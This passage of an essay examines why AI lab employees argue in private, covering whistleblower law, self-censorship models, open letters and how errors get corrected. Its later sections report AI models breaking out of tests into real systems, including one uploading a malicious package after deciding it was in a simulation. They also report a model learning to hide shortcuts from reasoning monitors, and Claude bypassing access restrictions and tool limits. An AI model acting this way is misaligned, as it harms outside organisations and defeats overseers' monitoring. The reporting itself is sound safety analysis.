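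The letter's signatories wrote that the companies "possess substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards (quoted in Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They did not trust the companies to share this information voluntarily. They argued that, with little government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

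The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish it. It also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. Under its proposals, employees would be free to raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

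The boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This would let employees override a confidentiality clause on their own judgement, and they might misjudge a danger or reveal something that helps an attacker. But if only the company can decide whether its channels have failed, it can always decide that they haven't. Having employees take the information to an independent body first would reduce both problems.

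OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The January 2026 version of its Raising Concerns Policy sets out how employees can report suspected breaches of the law or company rules, and forbids retaliation against them. Reporting wrongdoing this way is different from having permission to disagree with the company in public.

### What whistleblower laws protect

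The letter's signatories thought ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Legislators have since extended protection to people who report some dangers that break no law, but mostly when they report them to officials or inside the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A contract can't take this protection away. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and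 give people who use it monthly updates.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or the public. Other California law protects a wider range of employees, though mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking.

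A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not make them waive this protection. But like SB 53, the bill protects only reports to officials, Congress or the employer.

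British law matters most to DeepMind's London staff. It protects workers who reveal information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, and risks to anyone's health or safety. A contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void, so Google could not use its clause to prevent one. Radar Digital notes that protection can continue after a worker leaves.

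Workers who go public have a harder time getting legal protection than those who tell an employer or a regulator. Except in very serious cases, they must usually have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. They must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable. Liguori's claim that Google had ignored warnings about human rights might meet some of these tests, because it conveys information about possible harm to people. Her statement that no good technology can come from inside such companies is an opinion, and the law on disclosures would probably not protect it.

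The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects some public disclosures. People may go public if a report to the authorities has brought no adequate response, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a danger that the act does not address. It also does little for the many lab researchers who work in California or London.

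These whistleblower laws don't cover most of what lab employees argue about. An alignment researcher may think that her company is moving too fast, or that its plan for superintelligence won't work. An economist may think that his employer publishes only his team's favorable findings. Neither is reporting a crime or a specific danger, and both could be wrong. If their companies punish them for saying so in public, a whistleblower law is unlikely to help them.

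## Why lab researchers may keep their arguments private

A researcher whose contract allows public criticism may still decide against it, perhaps because readers will attribute whatever the researcher writes to the employer's influence and be less trusting the next time. The economists Glenn Loury and Stephen Morris worked out how such suspicion could silence people who are honest and free to speak. They were writing about political correctness, but their reasoning applies to any speaker whose audience suspects a hidden loyalty.

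### How suspicion can feed itself

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) starts from the fact that listeners treat a statement as evidence about the speaker as well as the subject. They read between the lines for the speaker's deepest commitments. Speakers know this, so they "write between the lines", choosing words to control what listeners infer.

Groups also punish members who seem not to share their values, as Loury noted in *Self-censorship* (1993). One of his examples is Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, who gave a speech in 1988 to mark fifty years since the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. He tried to explain why so many Germans had supported Hitler. Many listeners took the explanation for sympathy, and he resigned. Loury thought Jenninger's offence was going beyond the expected platitudes, which show respect but can't advance a moral discussion.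 Others who see what happened to him will stick to the platitudes.

Honest researchers may stop publishing even if nobody punishes them, as long as being suspected is unpleasant enough. Suppose 100 lab researchers have examined a system and could publish essays calling it safe. Twenty are loyal, meaning that they say whatever suits the company, and 80 are honest and found the system safe. If they all publish, a randomly chosen essay has a 20% chance of being by a loyal author. If 40 of the honest researchers decide that publishing isn't worth the suspicion, the chance rises to 33%, and if 60 drop out, it rises to 50%.

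Readers are right to become more suspicious at each stage, and every honest researcher who drops out makes it harder for the others to stay. Loury's *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* describes self-censorship as a social equilibrium in which each person's silence is a sensible response to everyone else's, so nobody can end it alone. His 1994 essay warned that a group can end up on a disastrous course that many members thought unwise from the start but nobody can criticise any more.

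### The price of a true reassurance

Morris (2001) modeled this idea mathematically in *Political Correctness*. In the model, an adviser knows something useful and wants the same outcome as the decision maker. The decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased, which gives the adviser a reason to lie to avoid looking biased.

To see why in a simplified version, suppose half of all lab speakers are loyal and always say "safe", the other half honestly report what they see, and half of systems are safe. Out of 100 speakers, the 50 loyal ones and 25 of the honest ones say "safe", so 50 of the 75 who say it are loyal. Hearing "safe" therefore raises the chance that the speaker is loyal from 1/2 to 2/3.

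An honest researcher therefore loses credibility by giving a true reassurance. If they truthfully call a second system safe, the chance that they are loyal rises to 4/5. A warning would have proved that they weren't loyal, because loyal speakers never give warnings.

The same sums apply to true warnings if readers think that loyal speakers always warn, perhaps because they believe that fear sells AI.

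| What the speaker says | Chance of loyalty if readers think loyal speakers always reassure | Chance of loyalty if readers think loyal speakers always warn |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 2/3 | 0 |
| "Dangerous" | 0 | 2/3 |

Readers who discount the reassurance still learn something from it. Of the 75 speakers who say "safe", 50 are talking about a safe system, so a reader's belief that the system is safe rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But honest speakers may stop giving true reports if they care about their reputations.

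Suppose a researcher has found a system safe, and readers think loyal speakers always reassure. Call the harm from misleading readers about this system c, and the value of having readers fully believe the next report V. If the researcher tells the truth, readers think there is a 1/3 chance that the researcher is honest. If the researcher gives a false warning, they think it is certain. If the value of credibility rises in proportion to that chance, lying pays when

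(1 − 1/3) × V > c,

that is, when the next report matters more than one and a half times as much as this one.

But if honest speakers warn about every system, readers can no longer tell from the warnings which systems are dangerous. Loyal speakers also want influence later, so they have a reason to copy the warnings, and then readers can't even tell which speakers are honest. Morris showed that an adviser who cares enough about reputation conveys no information. This can happen even if the adviser isn't vain. In a version of Morris's model where the adviser gives advice repeatedly, they guard their reputation only because they want their later advice, which is honest and useful, to have an effect.

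People who write in public can also say nothing, which is easier on the conscience than lying. Most researchers are silent on most questions, so staying silent on one more hardly affects what readers think of them. If readers suspect loyal speakers of being reassuring, an honest researcher who found a system safe would keep a credibility of 1/2 by staying quiet, but drop to 1/3 by telling the truth. We should therefore expect honest researchers with good news to stay quiet and those with bad news to speak up. The opposite should hold if readers suspect loyal speakers of warning.

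### Where the models fit lab researchers badly

An honest researcher who reported on every system would gain credibility on average, from 1/2 to 2/3. Half the reports would be warnings, which raise credibility to 1, and half would be reassurances, which lower it to 1/3. The models are therefore most worrying for someone who always has the same kind of news, such as a researcher who has written about extinction for ten years.

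A researcher's reputation also suffers less if readers eventually find out who was right. If honest researchers judge systems correctly 90% of the time, a reassurance that proves correct raises the chance that the researcher who gave it is loyal from 50% to only about 53%. This protects researchers who make short-term forecasts more than those who make claims about superintelligence.

Morris's adviser also gives only a conclusion. Readers can judge an argument better when they see its reasoning, so the silencing effect should be weakest for arguments like Carlsmith's about racing and strongest for claims that rest on a lab's unpublished results.

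Concern for reputation can even make experts more outspoken. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extended Morris's model and found circumstances in which unbiased experts take an unpopular position to protect their reputations. Similarly, a lab employee might criticise the company more harshly than they think it deserves, to prove their independence.

In the models, readers also discount arguments from people with a conflict of interest, but in the experiments on doctors and peer reviewers, many hardly did. But researchers decide what to publish based on the reaction they expect, and they may be wrong about it. Polite sceptics often keep their doubts to themselves. In a discussion under *Richard Ngo's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that some people there would hesitate to point out a conflict of interest publicly, for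 fear of looking like troublemakers. If only the angriest readers mention a researcher's employer, the researcher may misjudge what the others think.

### The 2025 debate over taking a public stance

In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau appealed on LessWrong to lab employees who had joined to make AI safer, thought the race between labs was unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence. They asked these employees to say so publicly and to press their companies to promise not to retaliate. They asked everyone else to praise those who spoke out and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who joined a lab and kept quiet. If readers did this, employees would lose credibility by staying silent, the reverse of what happens in the models.

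Buteau included an anonymised conversation, based on many he had had with friends, in which a friend won't publicly support an international agreement for fear of losing face with colleagues and perhaps getting fired. Buteau objects that this makes no sense, because asking for rules that bind every lab is more loyal than asking one's own lab to slow down alone. The friend accepts the logic but says "the vibes are all wrong". Buteau wrote both sides, so the conversation is hardly a neutral record, but the friend in it worries about colleagues rather than sceptical readers.

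Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that he would not do what the post asked, mainly because he disagreed with it. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that alignment was not so hard that every plan within the current approach was doomed. He also thought a public statement would achieve little. Either nobody would notice it, or people inside the lab would resent the trouble it might cause and he would lose influence with them. He particularly worried that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers".

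Nanda thought people who wanted to change a lab's culture would do better to write an internal memo and share it widely, or to post alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels, than to speak publicly. He argued that colleagues would see a frank comment in a company-wide channel, whereas most safety researchers have no public profile and their colleagues don't keep track of what they say outside the company.

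Nanda also explained how he thought large companies in any industry decide who may talk to the media, though he was not describing a written DeepMind policy. He said communications staff give permission to employees they trust not to produce an embarrassing headline, and often require the right to edit a podcast. An employee who causes trouble would probably lose that permission. The company might fire someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts against instructions, but Nanda was not sure it would.

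Nanda's practice in interviews was to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He admitted that people who watched a recent podcast of his without assuming this might draw false conclusions. He regretted that but thought it was an acceptable tradeoff.

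Nate Soares, of the nonprofit MIRI, replied that officials were drawing false conclusions too. He argued that policymakers were unsure whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better without the race. He distinguished saying that AI is risky, which labs do, from asking governments to stop every lab, including one's own. He said people would expect anyone who wanted governments to do that to say so, and several elected officials had told him they had noticed that labs didn't.

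Soares suggested that researchers could mention, in a friendly aside before or after a technical interview, that they thought stopping would be better. He thought that if a company withdrew permission over such a remark, the researcher could probably do more good elsewhere. Nanda answered that this read too much into a media policy. Different staff handle publicity and model training decisions, and a researcher may influence one group without influencing the other.

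Nanda also doubted that a handful of lab researchers would add much to Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings, and said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees made such a statement. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that even 12 respected people in one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

Soares expected that starting inside the labs would be easier than starting in policy offices. In policy offices, he said, people already have a reason to be dismissive, which is that lab employees would act differently if they really believed in the danger. His view comes closest to the suspected chain, because it treats outsiders' distrust as a reason to argue privately first. But Soares doesn't work at a lab, and he also wanted more public argument. Nanda, who works at a lab, gave other reasons for holding back.

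A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind described another reason, "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was worse at OpenAI. The commenter felt this fear even when they hardly minded whether they stayed at the company, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. They had once agreed with Nanda, but now believed that most people in an organisation just follow what everyone else seems to think, so a few honest individuals could change a great deal. Someone else doubted this, arguing that opinion in Washington had shifted because ChatGPT showed everyone what AI could do, not because a few people were brave.

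Several lab employees did take a public position in the comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Someone working on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be an improvement. This person regularly said such things inside Anthropic with few social consequences, but did not expect other labs to be as tolerant.

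Another commenter supported a global ban or pause and wrote that they had often said so in conversation, but didn't think they had ever written it in public. This is direct evidence of a difference between private and public speech. It also suggests that getting people to state such views publicly can be easy, since an appeal on a forum was apparently enough.

Other employees said they disagreed with the appeal. One OpenAI employee opposed a ban or pause but thought colleagues should feel free to argue for one. Another felt good about speeding up AI development, called the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny", and would support only an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence. Employees like these may say nothing about a ban because they don't want one.

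### Turner's attempt to change Google from inside

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Voice works better when leaders believe a member might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps them longer, which gives voice more time to work but can also lead them to put up with too much.

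Starting in early 2026, Alex Turner campaigned inside Google DeepMind for about three months before he left. He first tried to stop Google from supplying immigration enforcement agencies, and then from signing a Pentagon contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His account of leaving describes in unusual detail how a private campaign works.

Turner first posted a message in an internal discussion channel, and it got more than 125 heart reactions. He contacted the people who had reacted, and they helped him start a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 employees signed within a day or two. He also circulated a memo predicting that Google would give in to the Pentagon, though he doesn't think it persuaded the senior staff who read it.

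His most ambitious effort was a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body to oversee them. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. When he wrote to the senior staff again, they didn't reply. Google signed the contract in April.

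Hirschman's point about leverage was central to Turner's plan. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but would care a lot if Dean threatened to. He therefore spent much of the campaign trying to persuade Dean to make that threat.

Turner did not talk to the press during the campaign, even off the record. But the part of the campaign that had a visible effect was a public legal brief, signed by employees of Google and OpenAI, supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. Turner persuaded Dean to sign, and says he was responsible for 8 of DeepMind's 18 signatures. The New York Times then reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. The contract was delayed only temporarily, but the private proposal had no visible effect on it.

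This counts somewhat against Nanda's preference for internal persuasion. But Nanda was thinking largely of safer ways to train models, where a company may have less to lose by listening than it does in a negotiation with the government. Successful private arguments are also less likely to become public, because a researcher who talks managers out of a bad decision has good reason to stay on good terms with them, while one who fails may resign and write about it publicly.

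In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the story, Turner disputes the idea that ethical employees should stay to keep a "seat at the table". He argues that if these employees could not win one binding restriction in this contract, they are unlikely to win one anywhere. That is a fair challenge to people who justify staying by pointing to their influence, though he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

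Leaving allowed Turner to tell the story, but he could not prove it. He quotes nobody's private words without permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly," and says he cut material that would have supported his case. Fortune (2026) independently reported a "very public fight" between DeepMind and its staff over defence contracts, but the report doesn't confirm what anyone said in private.

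Turner says almost nothing about the lunch with Dean. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. But the contract would have been the same if Dean had made the threat and Google had ignored it. Dean left Google in August, and Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the deal. Readers can check the petition, the legal brief and the terms that journalists reported, but they have to take Turner's word for what did or didn't persuade the people in charge.

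### Other explanations for silence

Discounting is only one of several reasons why a lab researcher might not publish an argument, and each of them should leave different traces.

| Reason for not publishing | What the researcher would still do | What would lead them to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Readers discount lab employees | Argue freely with people who trust them | More trusting readers, or a move to a neutral employer |
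| Confidentiality or trade secrets | Publish opinions without the evidence | Permission to release the evidence |
| Dangerous information | Publish conclusions without the method | A defence against misuse |
| Lack of time | Write short comments instead of essays | A lighter workload |
| Fear of colleagues or managers | Repeat views that leaders already hold | Leaders' support for speaking out |
| Honest disagreement | Explain why they oppose a proposal | A proposal they agree with |

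Confidentiality clauses and trade secrets keep some arguments private. But they don't explain why a researcher would avoid saying that a ban would be good, and neither does concern about spreading dangerous information, since saying so reveals nothing about how any model works.

Secrecy is also common in AI safety outside the companies. One LessWrong commenter recalled agreeing, at 23, to work on a non-public project at MIRI. The commenter saw this as a real risk to their own thinking, and said MIRI had tried to reduce such risks. MIRI doesn't sell AI models, so people can keep research private for reasons other than an employer's commercial interest or public distrust of a company.

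Lack of time, one of Carlsmith's worries, is a mundane but probably important reason. A researcher writing an internal memo can assume that readers know the models and the company's plans, but in a public essay they would have to explain both and then face criticism from strangers. A researcher with one free afternoon may write the memo for that reason alone.

The 2025 debate is better evidence of honest disagreement and fear of people inside the company than of fear that readers will discount researchers' arguments. Buteau's friend feared colleagues, the former OpenAI employee feared angering people enough to be fired, and Nanda feared losing influence with senior managers. People may be reluctant to admit they fear not being believed, but that fear is not obviously more embarrassing than fear of one's boss.

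### What employees have signed

Open letters are a rough test of what lab researchers will say publicly, because readers can see who signed what. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. *Request to AGI organizations* counted seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind among the signatories, probably none from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. Two months later, many people at the labs signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. TIME reported that they included people in senior executive, research and policy positions.

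Lab employees were probably more willing to sign the statement than the pause letter because a pause would have stopped their own work, while the statement did not commit their companies to anything. Lab leaders also signed the statement, so employees who added their names were not defying anyone. Distrust of lab employees is unlikely to explain the difference, since readers had as much reason to discount the statement as the letter.

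An October 2025 statement against creating superintelligence asked for much more, but some lab employees still signed it. Dean Ball was among the critics who complained that it didn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Ball later signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, so he was evidently willing to take a public position on slowing AI when he agreed with the wording.

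The 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 lab employees had signed it by the day after its release. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nanda also signed, calling it "obviously good" to have the option of changing pace.

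Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Critics have accused Anthropic, more than any other lab, of using fear as marketing, so its employees had the most reason to expect readers to dismiss another warning, yet they were the most likely to sign. The prospect of being dismissed can't have deterred them much, at least when they were signing alongside hundreds of others. The figures fit better with the idea that support from a lab's leaders makes employees more willing to speak, though people who are already worried may also be more likely to join Anthropic.

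The letter is weaker evidence about open reasoning, because signing a paragraph takes a minute and reveals little of the signer's reasoning. Its wording also looks like the euphemism Loury predicted. Soares, whose critique Mowshowitz reproduces, complained that the public would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while signatories might mean machines that wipe out humanity. He compared the letter's opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed" to engineers saying the same about a bridge that might collapse.

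Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, saying a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. If he is right, the letter was ambiguous mostly because the signatories disagreed about how bad the danger was, not because they feared how the public would judge them.

At least one official took the letter seriously. In the statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Democratic congressman Gottheimer (2026) cited "the serious warnings from the people building them" as a reason for mandatory rules. This supports Soares's view that officials listen for what lab employees say, and is evidence against the assumption that officials see a warning as worthless if it comes from someone at a lab.

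### Measuring what researchers stop writing

One hypothesis is that lab researchers argue in private because their public arguments are discounted. It rests on models, which show that this could happen, and on testimony, which mostly points to other causes. A better test would count what researchers published before and after joining a lab and include a comparison group.

Suppose researchers published 12 posts a year before joining a lab and 5 afterwards, while similar researchers who moved to universities went from 12 to 9. Starting any new job would then account for about three of the seven lost posts, and joining a lab for the other four. Sorting the posts by subject would show whether people had stopped writing about AI policy in particular, and following those who later left the lab would show whether they started again.

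Even if people clearly posted less after joining a lab, that wouldn't show that readers' distrust was the cause, because their contracts and colleagues changed at the same time. Timing could help separate these causes. Accusations that lab warnings were marketing became much louder in September 2026, while most employees' contracts stayed the same. If distrust makes people keep quiet, employees who had been warning about AI should have posted less about it in the following weeks, relative to their posts on other subjects. The best-known responses went the other way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Hubinger publicly supported Coxon after his resignation. But a few prominent posts can't show how many lesser-known colleagues drafted a post and deleted it, so researchers would also have to ask them.

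## How private argument affects the correction of errors

When a researcher keeps an argument inside a company, for whatever reason, outsiders lose the chance to find the mistakes in it. The loss is small unless the researcher's colleagues would have missed those mistakes.

### What correction requires

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought kept science honest. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it ("universalism"). They should publish their findings and treat them as common property ("communism"). They should answer to other scientists and not to anyone who profits from a result ("disinterestedness"), and they should examine every claim before accepting it ("organised scepticism"). Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check the work, not because scientists were unusually virtuous.

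Researchers who keep their results private prevent others from checking them. Readers who discount an argument because of its author's employer also depart from Merton's norms, because they judge the claim by its source, though this is more excusable if the author has withheld the evidence.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino explained why critics need to differ from the author. She argued that evidence supports a claim only given background assumptions. For example, a rash is evidence of measles to a doctor who assumes measles causes such rashes. People seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so a like-minded group can reason carefully and still be wrong.

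Longino set four conditions for a community to correct itself, which she revised in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). The community needs public venues for criticism, and it needs uptake, meaning that people sometimes change their minds in response. Critics and authors need some shared standards, or they won't address each other's points. They also need rough equality of intellectual authority, so that a view can gain weight from expertise but not from rank or wealth.

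A lab can partly meet these conditions among its own staff. An internal channel can serve as a venue, as it did for Turner's petition at Google, and colleagues usually share standards. Equality is harder to achieve because some participants decide the others' pay and projects. Internal arguments also exclude outsiders, who are the least likely to share the company's assumptions.

### A safety claim that lasted six weeks

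On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

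Anthropic concluded on 30 July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy was to isolate the tests properly. But if the models had ignored signs that they were attacking real targets, Anthropic also needed to change how it trained them.

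Anthropic published details along with its conclusion, so readers could see that some of the details didn't fit the conclusion well. One of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A sceptic could reasonably ask why such a capable model had accepted such a poor reason.

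When a company makes an argument in a private memo, outside critics have to guess at it. They may refute a weaker version than the one that persuaded the company's managers, who can then dismiss the criticism as a misunderstanding. The same problem arises when a company publishes something vague. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI had named broad sources, such as public information and material from partners, which left critics very little to dispute.

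Anthropic then checked its own claim more thoroughly by re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with different evidence. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs of reality should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

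On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July claim. It now thought the models' behaviour reflected two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning that favoured whatever justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. The July conclusion had depended on a background assumption of the kind Longino described, namely that Claude's statements about its beliefs were reliable evidence of them.

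The July post had also described the newest of the three models as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the runs. The original result may therefore have been luck, and readers of the July post had no way to find that out.

Anthropic's own staff overturned the claim, using internal models and records. Public criticism may have spurred them on, though Anthropic attributes the change to its fuller analysis. But outsiders clearly influenced the search for incidents, which began in response to OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Anthropic was gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Before METR had investigated anything, this preparation turned up a set of records that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

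This is also a documented case of errors being missed in private. The January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. The people with access to the files had not looked closely enough, and outsiders could not check them.

Keeping an error private also means that rivals may repeat it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of its 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all run tests from which models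 reached the outside world. If OpenAI had described its incident only in an internal memo, Anthropic might not have started the review that led it to halt its cybersecurity tests.

A published correction may not reach everyone who heard the original claim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed the company's account of a misunderstanding with a testing partner and said the disclosures raised questions about how labs secure their tests. Someone who read only that article would still think the problem was mainly security, but anyone can check by comparing the July and September posts.

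An official who heard the July explanation in a closed briefing would be worse off, because they would have heard no critic point out its weak spots and would learn of the change only if the company came back to explain it. A company might well do so, but it has an obvious reason to correct a reassurance more slowly than a warning.

### The case for arguing in private

Colleagues with internal access can be much better critics than the public. Suppose a memo contains an error that each colleague has a 20% chance of spotting and each outsider a 2% chance. Ten colleagues would catch it 89% of the time, and matching that rate would take about 110 outsiders. Few technical essays get that many careful readers. Outsiders also can't find an error that is visible only in unpublished data.

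The advantage shifts to the outsiders if the error rests on an assumption that all ten colleagues share. None of the colleagues will catch it, while the 110 outsiders may still have an 89% chance of doing so. Colleagues and outsiders therefore catch different mistakes, so a company with excellent internal debate can still benefit from publishing.

Companies can also search on a scale that outsiders can't match. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is real evidence, but a Claude model did the checking. Anthropic also found that some of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. An outside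 team would have good reason to re-examine a sample of the records by hand.

People may also be franker in private, as Coxon found executives were about their fears. A junior researcher might tell five people in a meeting that the company's preferred safety method doesn't work, but hesitate to write it where a journalist or competitor could quote it. People also find it harder to abandon a position they have taken publicly. James Madison made this point about the closed convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787, saying that the delegates would never have adopted one if they had debated in public.

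Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. Regulators give people who report promptly some protection from penalties, so NASA learns of many errors that people would otherwise hide. An AI lab that punished staff for every embarrassing admission would probably learn of fewer errors.

In both examples, though, something was eventually released. Americans argued over the draft constitution for months before ratifying it, and NASA makes its reports available to other pilots after removing the names. The examples support letting people talk or report in private before anything is published, but not keeping the conclusions and the reasons for them secret indefinitely.

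Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a weakness in a hospital's computers that the hospital hasn't yet fixed. In July, Anthropic therefore described break-ins without naming the victims, so readers had to rely on its account of how serious the attacks were.

The July episode provides an argument for waiting. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. If it had waited until September, it might have published the right explanation the first time. But other labs would have gone six weeks without its advice to check their own records. Anthropic could have avoided this choice by publishing the facts in July and saying it didn't yet know why the models had behaved that way.

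### What labs have disclosed against their interest

Labs sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied to this reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Such a penalty may teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

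Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Somebody reading the reasoning would have seen mentions of 80 shortcuts instead of 89, and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

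In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in the original run. Outsiders can't inspect that original run, but researchers elsewhere can try the same comparison on their own models. Rivals also learn about a mistake they could easily make without noticing, because its main symptom looks like an improvement.

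The admission probably did Google little harm. The run was small and not part of any product, and the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It is unclear how long Google had known about it. Cheng described the passage as a "short snippet" and told LessWrong readers about it four days after the announcement. A public finding deep in a long document may get little criticism until somebody points it out.

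Anthropic had more at stake when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

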